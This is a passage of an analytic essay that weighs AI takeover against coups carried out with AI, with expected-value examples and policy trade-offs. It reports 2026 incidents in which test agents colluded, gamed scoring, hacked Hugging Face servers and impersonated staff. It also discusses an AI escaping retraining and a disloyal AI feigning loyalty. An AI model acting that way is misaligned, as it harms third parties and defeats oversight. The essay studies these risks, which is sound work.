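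Dictatorships have ended in ways that AI could prevent. Hadshar notes that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the work and the fighting. A dictator would still die, but a government run by AI could keep following his values. If one regime ruled the whole world, no foreign enemy could bring it down either. This assumes AI far more capable than today's. A president who seized power with drones this year would still need workers and face foreign enemies.

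### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent five days looking for ways to fool the scoring software.

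That search led about 700 of the agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

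Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Independent researchers later found that OpenAI agents had used a German programming wiki to share answers, making roughly 17,000 edits in May and June.

Other organisations had similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. It blamed an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The second rate is thousands of times higher, but the tests were different, so the rates do not measure whose models are safer. In October, agents probed a research group's website and impersonated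 its staff during another company's test, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They did not get any private data.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can act against their operators' wishes for days before anybody notices. It also makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation easier to believe, since nobody had told the agents to form a group. But the agents all came from one company and had the same kind of task, which gave them unusually good reasons to cooperate. AI systems from rival companies or armies might not have the same reasons.

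The attack is much weaker evidence about whether AI would seek power over people. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models were only trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent was not trying to break things. Fortune's July article said the models were looking for answers, whereas the later investigation found that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked, but on both accounts the aim was a better score. MIRI would answer that an AI can be dangerous without malice, and that these agents attacked a company because doing so was useful for an unrelated goal. That is a fair point, but Hugging Face was still able to shut the agents out.

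None of the incidents caused major damage. Most happened in tests where the AI's task was to hack something, so we can't infer from them how often agents doing ordinary work would attack anyone.

### Which should come first?

80,000 Hours has treated loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. As AI improved, the organization began to highlight power grabs by people as a separate issue, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. It now lists the concentration of power directly after loss of control. Davidson, by contrast, has called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

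The numbers support him on neglect. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned and under control. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration and, in September 2025, of one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

But a danger can be smaller and still deserve the next person's work. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster, $D$ the damage it would do, and $n$ the number of people already trying to prevent it. If each new person helps less as the field fills up, the value of adding one is roughly proportional to

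$$\frac{pD}{n}$$

Suppose AI takeover and a coup each have a 10 percent chance of happening, and that takeover would do 100 units of damage and a coup 25. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on preventing takeover and 40 on preventing coups. Multiplying probability by damage and dividing by the number of people gives 0.01 for takeover and 0.0625 for coups. In this example, one more person would do about six times as much good working on coups, even though a coup is only a quarter as bad. This assumes that both problems are equally easy to solve, and nobody knows whether they are.

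Published probabilities do not settle which danger is greater, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's essay contains several:

| Whose estimate | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | More than 90% | Human extinction, unless governments respond aggressively and soon |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
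| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, August 2023 | 10 to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |

Hinton's two figures could both be right if most of the danger came after the first 20 years, but they may just show how loosely people use such numbers. Leike's range covers almost every position in the debate. All four estimates are personal judgements, with no record of similar events to base them on.

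Hadshar gives no probability for extreme power concentration, but she calls it high enough to be very concerning and far from guaranteed. The count of past coups doesn't provide a probability either, because it measures how often plotters succeeded with human soldiers, mostly in poor countries, and not how often they will try with machines. In a September poll, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but the poll measured worry rather than how likely that outcome is.

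A coup with AI weapons looks more likely in the next few years than a catastrophe caused by autonomous superintelligence, because nearly everything it requires already exists. Whether it is also the greater danger depends on how much worse extinction would be.

### The $500 argument

In *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, YonatanK (June 2025) offered money to anyone who would seriously discuss the danger that a small group might use perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone else. He thought AI safety researchers ignored this danger. Researchers often define an existential risk as one to the human species, which would survive in this case. YonatanK replied that the average person would die along with their children and nearly everyone they knew, and would surely call that existential.

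He also thought that stopping AI development would prevent both disasters, whereas funding research on making AI obedient might help make a genocide possible.

One commenter, Mars_Will_Be_Ours, thought rule by a few was about as dangerous as superintelligence, because specialised machines could run mines and factories for a few rich owners who no longer needed anyone else. But he expected these owners mostly to compete with one another, which would make it harder for them to agree on a massacre. Seth Herd agreed that people neglected the risk but considered it milder than extinction. He thought even a murderous tyrant would probably rebuild some kind of civilisation, and he expected it to contain more joy than suffering unless the tyrant was a sadist.

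Mitchell_Porter saw human rule through AI as a stage on the way to rule by AI. He argued that a system that can act on its own has a use for greater intelligence, so it will tend to lead to superintelligence, and its human masters will lose control. He also doubted that the leaders of great powers would exterminate other nations, and thought they might prefer to take away those nations' advanced technology.

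Porter's doubt about extermination is reasonable, but it doesn't make the wider danger small. YonatanK chose the most extreme case. A ruler can do enormous harm without trying to kill everyone, as the Khmer Rouge did when it killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

### How much depends on values?

The commenter avturchin compared YonatanK's scenario with ageing, which will also kill him and everyone he knows. The only difference he saw between the scenario and extinction was the value of future generations. YonatanK answered that most people do not think of ageing as a risk, but care very much whether somebody kills their family.

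The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how far this disagreement goes, and measures each loss in billions of good lives. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and another 100 billion could live later.

| Outcome | Counting only people now alive | Counting future people equally |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 | 108 |
| A few kill almost everyone, and their descendants flourish | 8 | 8 |
| Permanent tyranny halves the value of every life | 4 | 54 |

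People who agree on every fact about AI could still want to prevent different things first, depending on how much they value future people. Someone who cares only about people now alive should consider the massacre as bad as extinction and twice as bad as the tyranny, but someone who counts future people equally should consider the tyranny almost seven times as bad as the massacre.

The figure of one half for tyranny also matters a great deal. Hadshar mentions reasons it might be too pessimistic: AI could make everybody rich, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture people. But someone willing to seize power may well have other bad traits. He might also make his own moral mistakes permanent, as if the Romans' views had become policy for ever.

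If life under the tyrant were worse than not living at all, tyranny would be worse than extinction on both counts. Davidson argues that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI takeover. That is possible, but the comparison depends on the values of an unknown ruler and an unknown machine.

Avturchin added that an AI powerful enough to take over might also be able to stop people from ageing. People now alive could then live for billions of years if civilisation lasted that long, so they would have a selfish reason to care about the distant future.

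### How each danger feeds the other

Research that makes AI obedient reduces the risk of AI takeover but makes a coup easier, because plotters no longer have to fear that their AI systems will turn on them. But an AI trained to follow the law, and to refuse a president who breaks it, is less useful to plotters than one trained to obey whoever gives the order.

However, refusal can also be dangerous. Mars_Will_Be_Ours pointed out that a well-meaning superintelligence owned by a murderer would have to escape before its owner could retrain it, and would look exactly like one with bad goals. Developers can avoid part of this problem by training AI to decline harmful work without resisting shutdown. The murderer could still switch it off, but he would then have to find another model willing to help.

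A leader who replaces his soldiers with machines would also make it much easier for a disobedient AI to defend itself. In most of Karnofsky's scenarios, such an AI has to gather money, allies and equipment before it can protect its computers. He notes that if AI already operated large numbers of drones and other weapons, it could fairly easily defend a piece of territory.

The risk of AI weapons rebelling depends on what controls them. A drone's guidance program cannot make plans, so a million drones running only such programs could not rebel. The risk arises if one general-purpose AI directs them all, which would also let a single person command them.

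A plotter who depends on AI also has to weaken human checks on it. Most people oppose his plan, so he can't ask independent experts to watch the system, and he may have to dismiss the employees who monitor it or withhold information from them. An AI whose goals differ from his would benefit greatly from this. It might even help him take power and keep him in office for a while, because foreign governments would rather negotiate with a person than with an AI.

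A successful coup is uncertain evidence that the AI is loyal, because a disloyal AI might also help the plotter take power. Suppose that before the coup there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is loyal, and that a loyal AI will certainly hand power to the plotter. If a disloyal AI would do the same 10 percent of the time, the coup's success raises the chance of loyalty to 91 percent. If a disloyal AI would do so 80 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 56 percent. A disloyal AI that is better at planning is more likely to play along, so the new ruler can infer less about its loyalty from the coup's success.

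Porter thinks that even a loyal superintelligence would end up doing most of the ruling, because it would do most of the thinking. Outsiders might then struggle to tell the two dangers apart, because a dictator who signs whatever his AI recommends still holds office but may no longer be making decisions.

Fear of one danger can also add to the other. Hadshar warns that leaders who expect the winner of the AI race to control everything will take bigger risks to win it, including with safety. Publicity about AI coups could also give people the idea of staging one, or persuade them to seize power before a rival does.

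### Could a coup prevent something worse?

Davidson has argued that working to prevent coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do it. One critic replied that a coup might end the competition that leads developers to neglect safety, in which case preventing the coup could do more harm than good.

Suppose AI takeover would be a loss of 100 and human takeover by coup a loss of 10, and let $p$ be the chance of AI takeover if no coup happens. If a coup removed that chance completely, preventing the coup would avoid a loss of 10 but add an expected loss of $100p$, so it would be a mistake whenever $p$ was above 10 percent. If the coup only halved the chance of AI takeover, the threshold would be 20 percent.

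The calculation is correct, but its assumptions favour the coup. A coup in one country would not end its race with other countries, and might make them hurry. It would also put AI in the hands of someone who had just removed the people watching it, which could raise $p$. Davidson thinks measures against coups do not usually increase the risk of AI takeover, but the effect varies by measure.

Centralising development in a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners, because the project would have no rivals. It would also keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, away from terrorists. But whoever ran the project would have better AI than anybody else, which is one of Forethought's main risk factors for a coup. MIRI doesn't think a single careful developer would be enough, because it expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

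Hadshar suggests sharing access to the best AI with many people when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. This would make it harder for a president or a company to act with AI that nobody else could match. It would not necessarily increase the risk of AI takeover, because Congress can use an existing model without building its own.

Having more developers can raise the risk that at least one loses control of a dangerous AI. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the overall risk would be 5 percent with one developer, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten. Several AI systems would not necessarily keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power protects people from one another but fails if the AI systems all cooperate against humans.

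**Slowing down** helps most with AI takeover and with coups that depend on superhuman AI. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the tools for controlling the pace of AI development. MIRI goes further and proposes a worldwide halt. Its first step is an "off switch", which would require governments to track the necessary computer hardware and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites.

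YonatanK is right that such a halt would address both dangers, but only for AI that does not exist yet. A president would still have his drones, cameras and face-matching software. The off switch could also become a source of power, since officials who decide which projects must stop could exempt their own. Joint control by several countries would make this harder to do secretly, but it would also slow down the shutdown of an AI that was already out of control.

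Limiting autonomous weapons would reduce both dangers, with no obvious trade-off between them. If the law capped the number of armed machines that one headquarters could direct, a plotter would have fewer to use and a disobedient AI would have fewer to take over. The main drawback is that a country that kept the limit could lose a war to one that ignored it. The limit would also protect more against plotters than against an AI, because plotters need armed force to seize the government, while an AI might gain power through money, hacking or human helpers long before it needed weapons.
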